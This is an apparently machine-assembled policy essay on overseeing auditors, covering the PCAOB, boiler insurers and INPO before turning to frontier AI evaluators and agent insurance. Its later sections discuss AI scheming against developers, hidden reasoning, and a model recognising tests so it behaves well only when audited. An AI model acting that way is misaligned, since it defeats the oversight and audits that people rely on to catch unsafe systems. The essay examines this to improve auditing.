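In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Its inspectors are its own employees, so a firm cannot choose who inspects it. Listed companies fund it through a compulsory fee. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years.

Some accountants worried that replacing peer review with PCAOB inspection had sacrificed expertise for independence. Peer reviewers were practising partners and managers with current knowledge, while the PCAOB's inspectors had left their firms. The inspectors still had an average of 12 years' experience in practice, so the loss was probably modest. A new inspector of AI auditors could not hire staff with that much experience in the field.

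The PCAOB's published reports were less useful to clients than peer reviews had been. Lennox and Pittman examined 545 early reports and found that a firm's market share did not change with the number of faults in its report. They traced this to the lack of an overall grade and to a law that kept criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixed them within 12 months.

Firms have a reason to fix the faults that the PCAOB criticizes in secret, because it publishes the criticisms if they don't. It took a long time to do this to one of the Big Four, the largest accounting firms. In October 2011 it released criticisms of Deloitte from a 2007 inspection, the first time it had published unresolved faults at a Big Four firm, according to Treasury & Risk's *PCAOB Faults Deloitte on Audits* (2011). The PCAOB still publishes criticisms that firms haven't resolved, and in September 2026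 it expanded two earlier reports for this reason (PCAOB, 2026).

### What the deficiency rates measure

The PCAOB's best-known figure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, which means the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The figures below come from *Audit Deficiency Rate Drops in 2024 in Sign of Improvement* (Ho, 2025), *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (Thomson Reuters, 2025) and *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026).

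| Inspection year | All inspected firms | Big Four |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 29% | 12% |
| 2021 | 34% | 16% |
| 2022 | 40% | 26% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 38% | 20% |
| 2025 | 23% | 8% |

(The PCAOB first gave 39% for all firms in 2024, based on what its staff expected the final reports to contain.)

The Big Four's deficiency rate fell during the 2010s and then rose sharply, according to Going Concern's *The PCAOB Won’t Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms This Year*. In 2023, after more than twenty years of inspections, inspectors found that auditors had failed to gather enough evidence in nearly half of the audits inspected.

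That does not mean nearly half of all company accounts were wrong. Inspectors choose audits largely by risk, as Flook (2026) notes in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, so the sample is probably worse than average. The PCAOB (2026) also cautions that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the accounts contain a material error. The auditor may have failed to check a figure that was correct.

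The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), which gives the auditing industry's view, notes that only one of 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. The 312 audits were apparently all done by the six largest firms. This result is more reassuring about the accounts than about the auditors, because audits are meant to find the rare company whose figures are wrong, and an auditor who checked nothing would also be right about most companies.

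The rates are also unreliable for ranking firms. Deloitte had deficiencies in three of its 64 inspected audits, or 5%, while KPMG's rate was 13%, equivalent to about eight out of 64. If both firms were equally good, chance would produce a gap that large about 15% of the time.

The drop in 2025 is too big to be luck, but people disagree about the cause. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) suggests that the regulator may have become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had cut the board's budget and replaced all but one of its members. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 28% to 5% in a year. If the Big Four had kept improving at their 2023–2024 pace, their combined rate would have been 14% instead of 8%.

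The post also points to the dates on the four firms' reports, which were spread over nine weeks. A year earlier, all four reports had carried the same date. Firms can challenge draft findings before the board and then the SEC, so the later reports may be the ones that had findings removed. The post acknowledges that this is speculation about a confidential process.

Enforcement slowed during 2025. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026) counts 28 completed actions over audits before the previous chair left in July, and five in the rest of the year. But enforcement staff punish firms for past work, so the slowdown is only indirect evidence about how inspectors judged new audits.

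There is also evidence that audits did improve. Preliminary results showed progress at the largest firms in 2025, before the new chairman took office in February 2026. Smaller American firms with little political influence also improved. Among those with over 100 listed clients, the rate fell from 52% to 18%. The rate for foreign members of the global networks rose slightly, from 24% to 26%, which would be unlikely if inspectors had simply become more lenient with everyone.

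Some of the improvement is probably real, but nobody outside the PCAOB can say how much. If the law allowed it, the board could narrow the dispute by publishing how many draft findings it dropped after firms objected. A stronger test would be for a second team of inspectors to reinspect a random sample of the 2025 audits using the 2023 standard.

### How long the first sanctions took

| Scheme | Start | Early sanction | Delay | Did quality improve afterwards? |
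| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment cards | 2006 | CSO loses its approval in 2011 | About 5 years | No public measure |
| Carbon credits | First project registered in 2004 | The board suspends DNV in 2008 | About 4 years | No public measure, and SGS had similar faults in 2009 |
| PCAOB | 2002 | Unresolved faults at Deloitte published in 2011 | About 9 years | Deficiency rates have both risen and fallen |

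The PCAOB had disciplined small firms from 2005, so its delay was less serious than it looks. Disciplining the largest firms is a harder test, because their clients would struggle to replace them. POGO, a watchdog group, nonetheless called the board a "feckless enforcer" in *How an Agency You've Never Heard of Is Leaving the Economy at Risk*.

Some delay is reasonable, because inspectors need finished audits to examine and, in fairness, firms should have a chance to correct their faults before they are expelled. But during those four or five years, auditors had little evidence that anyone would punish bad work, while their clients relied on the results.

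Only the PCAOB produced a regular measure of quality, and even that depends on how strict its inspectors are. A new scheme could do better by redoing a small random sample of audits every year from its first year. Without early figures, nobody will be able to tell whether later reforms helped.

### What California can do about a bad AI auditor

California has written down grounds for sanctions before designating any auditors, which is earlier than usual. SB 813's grounds for suspension, which include poor documentation and doubts about competence, would have covered most of what inspectors found at DNV and SGS. But the CDM found those faults by sending inspectors to the auditors' offices. If California's procedures don't include visits or file reviews, the agency will have to rely mostly on tips from outsiders and on annual reports from the organisations themselves, which are unlikely to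 report their own incompetence.

From 2029, AB 1405 adds a complaint channel and protects auditors' employees who use it. An employee could report things that no file would show, such as a manager's order to delete a finding about Tarn. But a small audit firm may have only three or four people on a frontier audit, so the manager could probably guess who complained.

The agency also has to answer the complaints, whereas most test calls to New York's agency never reached it. A complaint about technical judgment, such as whether Tarn's test was too easy, would need an investigator with enough technical knowledge to assess it.

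### A PCAOB for AI

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists credible oversight of auditors among the things frontier audits will need. A public body like the PCAOB could provide that oversight, with its own inspectors and the power to open any AI auditor's files. Frontier developers could fund the body through a compulsory fee, as listed companies fund the PCAOB.

The main worry is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The PCAOB is partly protected from this because auditors can't choose their inspectors or withhold the board's funding. Brundage and colleagues propose safeguards for auditors, including disclosure of financial relationships and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and the AI industry. The same rules would make sense for inspectors.

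Cooling-off periods are a problem in a field this small. If inspectors had to wait two years after leaving a developer, the body would lose many of the people who know how developers test their models, and those who joined later would have out-of-date knowledge. It might be better to hire people at once but bar them from auditing their former employer.

None of this protects the body from politicians. The PCAOB has secure funding from companies, but the SEC appoints its board and must approve its budget. The SEC replaced nearly the whole board within about a year. An AI body could face similar pressure from a government that wanted its country's developers to move faster. Fixed terms for board members would help, as would requiring the board to publish how many of its inspectors' findings it had overruled.

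The body would also need to publish results that buyers could use. Langenbucher suggests that AI auditors disclose their testing methods and standards in aggregate, and give each client a compact certificate or score. A score would be easier for the hospital to use than a list of deficiencies, but the hospital would need to know that inspectors had checked the auditor who awarded it.

### Auditors whom nobody can inspect

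Oversight of an AI auditor currently depends mostly on what other work the auditor does. An accreditation body can inspect the firms it accredits to certify AI management systems. Peer reviewers can examine an accounting firm's SOC 2 files, and national authorities in the EU oversee their notified bodies. A specialist laboratory or consultancy that tests frontier models may fall outside all these arrangements.

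Illinois does not close this gap, because nobody there is assigned to routinely read auditors' files. The redacted reports the state receives might reveal an obviously poor audit, but a well-written report on tests the auditor never ran would be much harder to spot.

The White House accord leaves the same gap a year earlier, as its published commitments do not give anyone the power to inspect the auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor argues that the accord needs rules for auditors, partly to stop those who don't do the work properly from undercutting those who do.

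## Insurers, industry peers and governments as the first inspectors

Some dangerous industries had careful inspections long before they had professional auditors, because somebody else had a good reason to inspect them. Insurers inspected steam boilers because they had to pay for explosions. Nuclear power companies inspect one another because an accident at one plant could ruin them all. Governments test AI models largely to find out whether the models threaten national security.

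| Inspector | What it knows | What it can lose | Where it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insurer | Past accidents and claims | Money, up to the limit of the policy | Losses too rare or too large to price |
| Industry peers | How people do the work in practice | Their own business, if one accident discredits the industry | Companies that stay out, and findings the public never sees |
| Government evaluators | Security threats, including secret information | Public trust and political support | Companies that refuse access, and governments that want the industry to grow |

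### The company that insured boilers

In 1880, 170 steam boilers exploded in the United States, killing 259 people and injuring 555, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, gives 159 for the same year.

The higher count came from the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which opened in 1866 and was the first American company to insure boilers. According to Munich Re, which now owns the company, the idea came from a discussion club whose members thought insurance would give owners a reason to have their boilers inspected and would guarantee the quality of the inspection. An association in Manchester had inspected boilers since 1855 without insuring them, and another English company added insurance in 1859.

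The founders had very little data. According to Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* (about 1916), they looked at the short record of the English companies but probably set their prices mostly by judgment. They charged between 1% and 1.5% of the insured sum each year. A plant with two boilers and $4,000 of cover might have paid $40 a year.

By Fitch's time, inspections took up about half of the premiums. If that share also applied to the $40 policy, skipping the inspection would have saved the company $20 a year. That would have paid off as long as it raised the yearly chance of a total loss by less than one in 200. With $400,000 of cover and the same inspection cost, the increase would have had to be less than one in 20,000. An insurer therefore has much more reason to inspect carefully when it has promised to pay a large sum.

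For decades, until a few years before Fitch wrote, insurers considered about $5,000 per boiler a proper average for a policy. In 1905, a boiler explosion and fire in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people and destroyed about $250,000 of property, of which a $5,000 policy would have covered about 2%. Policies later grew to several hundred thousand dollars and also covered deaths and injuries.

In 1915 the boiler inspectors recorded 178,992 defects and classed 22,077 of them as dangerous, including 1,616 faulty blow-off valves and 40 boilers with no pressure gauge. The inspectors worked for companies that sold inspections, so they had some interest in finding defects, although defects such as a missing pressure gauge are hard to exaggerate.

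Insurers had been inspecting boilers for almost fifty years when ASME published its boiler code in 1914–15. Invention & Technology calls the code the first comprehensive standard for designing, building, inspecting and testing boilers. In 1919 the chief boiler inspectors of states and cities formed the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, which gave commissions to inspectors who passed its examination. A commission made it easier for an inspector approved in one state to work in another. Boiler inspection therefore began with inspectors, followed by a common standard and then a common qualification, which is the reverse of the order that most AI laws are based on.

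### How much did inspection help?

The best evidence comes from steamboat boilers, which Hartford's business did not depend on. In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) studied steamboat explosions on America's western rivers. They found that the safety law Congress passed in 1852 sharply reduced explosions at first, while its 1838 law did not.

Both laws required inspections, but the 1838 law specified little about what inspectors should know or test, while the 1852 law required pressure tests, licensed engineers and supervising inspectors. This difference probably explains at least part of the result. An AI law that requires an audit without describing a competent one could have the same weakness as the 1838 law.

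Even so, steamboats had been getting steadily safer per passenger-mile, both before the laws and between them. Langlois and colleagues suggest that the federal government may have improved safety more by funding boiler research than by regulating boilers.

Inspection could apparently work without an insurer. Most locomotive boilers were uninsured, but Fitch noticed fewer explosions after federal officials began to oversee how railways built and inspected them. *Running out of steam* (2007), a study of the federal inspection bureau from 1912 to 1940, found documentary evidence that the bureau's work sharply reduced locomotive defects through the 1920s.

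Hartford's own contribution is much harder to measure. Engineers were also learning to build better boilers, and owners who bought insurance may have been more careful than others. The number of boilers in use changed too, so the count of explosions can rise even as each boiler becomes safer. Record-keeping remained a problem for a long time. The National Board's *The Trend of Boiler/Pressure Vessel Incidents* (1997) covers only five years because the board had recently changed its report form to make the data more accurate and consistent.

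### Nuclear plants that inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That year the companies that ran America's nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect all the plants. Membership is voluntary, but every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026).

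The companies had a strong financial reason to join INPO. The Price-Anderson Act, a federal law, requires all reactor owners to contribute if damages from an accident at one plant exceed that plant's insurance. The commentator Devanney argues that Three Mile Island made the owners realise they were effectively insuring one another. Devanney adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to buy insurance.

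INPO's review teams include engineers and operators on loan from other utilities. They visit a plant, watch its staff work and compare what they see with good practice elsewhere. Someone who has run a control room can tell when a crew is following a procedure only because visitors are present. The reviewers on loan also bring ideas back to their own plants, and they know that people from the plant they are criticising may later inspect theirs.

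Between visits, INPO collects data on equipment, power output and unusual events. If it sees a large enough gap in the data or during a review, it writes an "area for improvement", as its executive Jeff Place explains in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

INPO also gives each plant an overall rating from 1, the best, to 5. Chief executives must attend a meeting on the evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The chairman of one power company said he always knew what was going on at his nuclear plant but knew less about his coal plants. The industry's own insurer uses the ratings to set premiums, so a bad rating is not only embarrassing but also makes insurance more expensive.

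The plants pay for INPO, as Tarn pays its auditor. But a plant that dislikes its rating cannot switch to a more lenient inspector, and leaving INPO would put its insurance at risk.

Some evidence suggests that this works. Camacho describes 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. Place puts the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million, which helps explain why the companies put up with the inspections.

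The absence of another accident like Three Mile Island is weaker evidence. Such accidents were rare before INPO too, and the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), also tightened its rules after 1979.

### What secrecy cost, and what the regulator added

INPO keeps its plant reports private. This encourages staff to admit mistakes, but people who live near a plant cannot find out whether it has had a poor rating for years. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to deny a public-interest group's request for safety reports that INPO had voluntarily given the agency. Researchers also cannot easily check whether INPO has become more lenient. If AI developers copied this system, the hospital would learn little about Tarn beyond its membership.

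Private criticism also has limits when a company ignores it. INPO repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania and could embarrass its owner in front of its peers, but only the regulator, the NRC, could force the plant to close. Serious problems continued, and in 1987 the NRC ordered a shutdown after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room.

The NRC and INPO now depend heavily on each other. The NRC relies on INPO to oversee some training programmes, and the two prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) together. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and has also pointed to the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer NRC inspections. This seems risky, because companies probably take INPO more seriously when they expect the NRC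 to act if they don't.

New companies are also less eager to join. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, another of the nine, said it was too early to commit before the NRC had settled how it would oversee small commercial reactors. INPO developed its methods around large conventional reactors, so their hesitation is reasonable. But most of these companies have never built a reactor, and they would probably benefit most from the help of people who have run one.

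AI developers would find this harder to copy. American utilities mostly had local monopolies when they founded INPO, so they lost little by lending an engineer to another utility. Tarn would be showing its unreleased models to direct competitors. If a competitor's model caused a disaster, the public reaction might hurt Tarn, but Tarn might also gain the competitor's customers. Developers therefore have less reason than reactor owners to care about each other's safety, at least until an accident frightens all of them.

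### Governments that do the testing themselves

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's technology department, tests advanced models before and after their release. It examines whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon, and how easily users can get around its safeguards. It also studies whether models might escape human control.

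Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and writes guidance on testing. It also evaluates foreign models, and in 2025 it found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were much easier than American ones to trick into following malicious instructions.

These evaluators have two advantages over private auditors. They can work with colleagues who hold secret information about weapons and foreign hackers, and they don't lose a fee when they criticise a model. However, a developer can usually refuse to cooperate, and both governments want their AI industries to grow. An institute that embarrassed an important company might put its budget or access at risk.

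Neither institute issues certificates, and neither has set a general pass mark. Tarn could truthfully tell the hospital that a government institute had tested its model, even if the institute had found serious problems.

Government testers could still help train private auditors. They have tested more frontier models than most private firms, so they could witness the first private audits and later hand that role to an accreditor, much as FedRAMP did with the review of its assessors. But a researcher who spends two weeks watching an auditor has two fewer weeks to test models or work alongside a developer's staff.

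### Insurance for AI agents

Private insurers are divided about AI. *AI exclusions are spreading* (Insurance Business, 2026) reports that more policies are excluding AI. It also describes Harbor, a start-up that plans to monitor all of a company's AI agents, block their bad decisions and insure the remaining risk. AI agents are systems that act on a user's behalf, for instance by editing code or sending messages. *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* (McGee, 2026) reports that the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy.

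An insurer that excludes AI from its coverage has no financial reason to inspect it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, is trying to sell inspection and insurance together, as Hartford did. In 2025 it launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society.

The standard has 51 requirements, according to The Next Web's *Lovable’s answer to enterprise AI risk is an insurance policy from Lloyd’s* (2026). For certification, an audit firm examines the company's policies and controls once a year. AIUC tests the agent itself, partly by trying to make it misbehave, and repeats the tests every quarter. The quarterly tests are an advantage over an annual audit because a company can change the model behind an agent in an afternoon. But the certificate reflects only the annual audit,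 so a buyer should also ask for the latest retest, as Zeltser advises in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*.

The insurance comes through Lloyd's of London and covers customers of a certified agent against failures the standard is meant to prevent. The sellers argue that this gives the tester "skin in the game". The phrase comes from *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with an AIUC co-founder and someone from Schellman, the first firm to audit against the standard.

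The argument for using insurers as inspectors is sensible but limited. An insurer finds out about a bad audit when a customer files a claim, and then it has to pay. Insurance can therefore make a bad audit more likely to be discovered and more expensive for whoever did it.

How much a lenient test costs AIUC depends on its share of the claims. Suppose leniency raises the chance of a $1 million claim by ten percentage points, for an expected cost of $100,000. If AIUC paid the whole claim, it would have a good reason to test properly. If it paid a tenth and other insurers paid the rest, its expected cost would be only $10,000, which it might recover from another certified client's fees and premiums. A buyer should therefore ask AIUC how much of each claim it pays itself.

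The other insurers could insist on strict tests, but they would need enough expertise to recognise a weak one.

### One company with many jobs

AIUC wrote the AIUC-1 standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance. Zeltser cites Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at every step. Hartford also combined inspection with insurance, but its customers mainly wanted to avoid explosions at their own plants, whereas a company that wants an AIUC-1 certificate may mainly want to win customers.

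The company seeking certification also chooses its auditor and which agent to certify. According to Zeltser, the standard does not define "AI agent", so the company has a lot of freedom over the scope. Some requirements on safety and effects on society involve judgment and can be met with documents alone.

Audit firms are joining quickly. The American accounting firm Sensiba first received provisional accreditation, and Sensiba (2026) announced full accreditation on 4 November. BSI also offers the audit of controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. AIUC, which needs auditors to sell certificates, accredits both firms for this standard. The American Society for Quality Control also gave itself authority when it founded the Registrar Accreditation Board, but that board did not insure the factories.

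In October 2026 AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, announced a joint offering that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The offering is in a pilot phase, and the Journal of Accountancy reports that the partners expect a full launch in early 2027.

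The combination makes sense in principle because the SOC 2 report covers how a company protects its systems, while AIUC-1 covers what the agent does. The accountants also bring professional rules and peer review, though a peer reviewer checking a SOC 2 file might not know whether AIUC's technical tests were any good. Desai, whose firm Schellman sells these audits, calls the offering promising but warns that better methods alone cannot guarantee credible results.

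### What the sellers have not shown

None of this shows that certified agents cause smaller losses. AIUC does not appear to have published how many claims its customers have made, how much insurers paid, or how these figures compare with losses from uncertified agents.

Certification announcements tend to describe the testing. KPMG (2026) says that its certified AI platform went through more than 900 technical tests, including attempts to make it follow hidden malicious instructions. This is more useful than a policy document, but a buyer also needs to know how many tests the platform failed, how serious the failures were, and whether the tests resembled the buyer's own use of it.

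Comparing insurance claims for certified and uncertified agents would not show whether certification works either, because careful companies may be more likely to apply, which would make certification look more effective than it is. TRUSTe's privacy seal had the opposite problem because it attracted too many untrustworthy websites. Insurers could learn more by comparing only similar agents, or by checking whether an agent's results in AIUC's tests predict its later claims.

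Insurers that start by guessing what to charge for covering AI agents may be able to correct their prices fairly soon, because agents do many small tasks and some go wrong in ways that people can count, such as a wrong refund or a deleted file. The founders of Hartford Steam Boiler also began by guessing their prices, and they could correct them because boilers exploded often enough to provide data on losses.

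### Accidents that insurers cannot count

With 170 explosions a year, chance alone would typically move the total by about 13, the square root of 170. If better inspection had cut the number to 85, insurers would have noticed within a year.

Catastrophes from frontier models would be too rare for insurers to learn from them whether audits work. Suppose ten developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. On average there would be one every ten years, or one every twenty if excellent audits halved the risk. An insurer could wait for decades without learning whether the audits had helped.

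A clean record would not reassure it much either. Ten developers that go five years without a catastrophe have 50 safe years between them. If the yearly chance for each developer is p, and the years are independent, the chance of such a record is

(1 − p)^50

This falls to 5% when p is about 5.8%. The record is therefore strong evidence only that the risk is below about 6% a year, which would still be alarmingly high. The calculation also assumes the risk stays constant, but new models could easily raise it.

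AI failures are also less independent than boiler explosions. Thousands of agents could run on Tarn's model, and a single flaw in it could lead all of their owners to file claims in the same week. An insurer that priced each policy as a separate risk could run out of money to pay them.

Policy limits weaken the incentive further. Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk starts at $1 billion when the harm is financial. An insurer whose policy is capped at $10 million would pay at most 1% of the smallest such loss, so it would have little more reason to prevent a billion-dollar disaster than a $10 million one.

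Fitch recognised a similar problem with boilers. He thought insurers could not predict their worst disasters from past ones, any more than they could predict an earthquake, and that the wisest response was to provide the best possible inspections.

AI insurers could also track warning signs that occur more often than disasters. Hartford's inspectors counted defects, and INPO tracks unexpected shutdowns. An AI insurer could count how often Tarn's safeguards failed in a test or an agent did something its user had forbidden. Engineers knew how a stuck safety valve could lead to an explosion, but researchers know much less about which small failures of an AI model make a catastrophe more likely. An insurer could therefore reward Tarn for reducing the wrong ones.

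## What the past predicts for audits of frontier AI developers

Catastrophes are too rare for insurers to learn from them whether frontier audits work, so buyers have to look at who did the audit, what the auditors saw and what they were allowed to publish. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators at the end of 2025 had only the access that ordinary users have. They mainly tested models for dangerous capabilities and, increasingly, for tendencies such as deceiving users. Few examined how the company made decisions about risk. Confidential contracts usually set the terms, and some developers published results without naming the evaluator.

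### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues' scale of confidence has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The dates are their January 2026 forecasts of when each level would become feasible.

| Level | Access | Duration | What the auditor can find | Feasible | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, plus a few internal documents and interviews | Weeks to a few months | Glaring faults, while taking most company statements on trust | Already | $300,000 to $600,000 |
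| AAL-2, moderate | Some model internals, test logs, computing records and interviews across departments | Months | Negligence and cherry-picked results in the areas examined | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | All models, and any relevant document or employee | Several years | Most concealment | Perhaps early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Continuous | Deliberate deception, even by a company with ample resources | Perhaps late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

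A high level does not mean that a developer is safe. An AAL-3 audit could show with great confidence that Tarn's safeguards are terrible.

An auditor can report more at AAL-2 than at AAL-1. At AAL-1, the auditor might report finding no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could add that they had repeated Tarn's own tests and confirmed that Tarn followed its release rules for that model.

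Brundage and colleagues put the best practice of the time at AAL-1. One of their first examples is METR's review of an Anthropic risk report. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The Illinois law does not refer to these levels.

The costs are rough estimates, and the dates for the two highest levels assume that heavy investment begins soon. Several contributors work for organisations, including METR, that do this kind of assessment, so they stand to benefit from demand for it. The scale is still useful because it requires auditors to state what they accepted without verifying.

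### METR at Anthropic and Transluce at OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier company to give outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September. Both companies then announced arrangements.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that a METR team has started receiving this access. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture.

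OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as evaluators. Their terms differ. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account, while Сизов (2026) quotes Anthropic's terms for METR in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*.

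| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Company laptops, office space and roughly the tools that Anthropic's own risk teams use | For six weeks, a handful of models, selected alignment tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| Payment | None for the assessment METR published in November, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models | None, though OpenAI covers computing costs |
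| What the company can redact | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Intellectual property and other non-public information, on request |
| What the evaluator can publish | Its own assessments, including its view of whether the redactions were justified | Its findings on released models, the access OpenAI refused, and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions |

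The category of information that OpenAI can ask to redact looks much broader. Almost everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public, so OpenAI could ask Transluce to remove most of its evidence. But Transluce keeps editorial control and will give its complete report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Even narrow categories of redaction can remove a lot of evidence. METR published its first assessment from this period on 5 November, after the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not be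 surprising. It also said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Readers therefore know METR's conclusion and how uncertain it was, but they cannot check much of the reasoning. This does not prove that Anthropic abused its right to redact, because the most informative evidence about how a company trains its models may also be what its competitors most want to see.

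METR's assessment resembles AAL-2 in its length and its access to staff and internal data. But METR was studying the pace of progress, whereas an AAL-2 audit would also have to examine Anthropic's safety practices. Transluce's six-week engagement is closer to AAL-1, although Transluce will see some safety documents normally reserved for AAL-2. Neither engagement leads to a certificate.

### Apollo's dispute with OpenAI

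Apollo Research specialises in scheming, which means that a model covertly works against its developer. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff would spend four months at OpenAI on four questions:

- whether training rewards models for undermining their developer's control
- whether tests can provoke this behaviour
- whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally
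- whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

By early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, had complained publicly that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI said the pilot would provide access to models, training records, monitoring information, staff support and computing resources. Both statements could be true if the records covered only a small part of the company's work. Researchers at another group, Nightingale, said Apollo might be unable to reach a definite result.

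NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) had already called the pilot much more restrictive than what Altman promised, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators and thinks the pilot plausibly satisfies the White House accord, but not Altman's pledge. This seems fair, because the accord doesn't specify the scope of its audits, so a company can comply with a very small audit.

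### Few audits refer to a standard

Evaluators also have few agreed criteria. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and found 58 on AI audits that examine how a system's parts work together. Fewer than 5% of these, or at most two, cited an established standard or certification. The 58 documents proposed or used more than 28 auditing approaches to assess 33 qualities, and most described no external, independent auditor.

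The review by Davis and colleagues is good evidence that researchers had not settled on a common audit method by late 2024, but weak evidence about what auditors do now, including in frontier audits. Davis and colleagues ran their searches in November 2024. About two-thirds of the documents proposed an audit method instead of applying an existing one, and only 29% dealt with general-purpose, generative or multi-modal systems. Commercial auditors may also follow standards without publishing papers about it.

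### How frontier audits differ from earlier schemes

Earlier schemes mostly had many clients, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and few organisations can assess them. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. An evaluator with three developers as clients would lose a third of its work if it fell out with one, compared with 1% for a firm with a hundred clients. Developers also depend on evaluators. A developer that dismissed METR would struggle to find an equally credible replacement and would have to explain the dismissal. But a developer can also apply pressure quietly by refusing a request or answering it late, and the evaluator's main response is to complain in public.

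Findings also go out of date much faster. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model, its filters and the tools it can use. Suppose Tarn releases a new model every four months, and an auditor takes three months to assess the January release. The report comes out in April, a month before Tarn replaces the model. With one audit a year, the latest report describes the current model for only one month in twelve. Findings about how Tarn makes decisions should last longer, which is one reason to audit the organisation as well as its models.

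Much of the evidence can come only from the developer. PIP's certifier could have asked the gel supplier about its deliveries, but usually nobody outside Tarn has a record of its internal tests. Brundage and colleagues suggest a check, which they consider technically difficult, that compares the total computing power a company uses with the amount its declared training runs account for. A large gap could reveal a hidden model, just as comparing gel purchases with implants could reveal a discrepancy.

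A model may also behave differently during a test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this among the reasons testing only the finished model is not enough. Suppose Tarn's model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks, but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those. An auditor who runs 1,000 tests would expect to see one failure instead of ten, and would have a 37% chance of seeing none. If the model could not recognise tests, that chance would be about 0.004%. Unannounced inspections can catch a factory that cleans up for visitors, but they would not help if the model can tell from the test itself that it is being tested.

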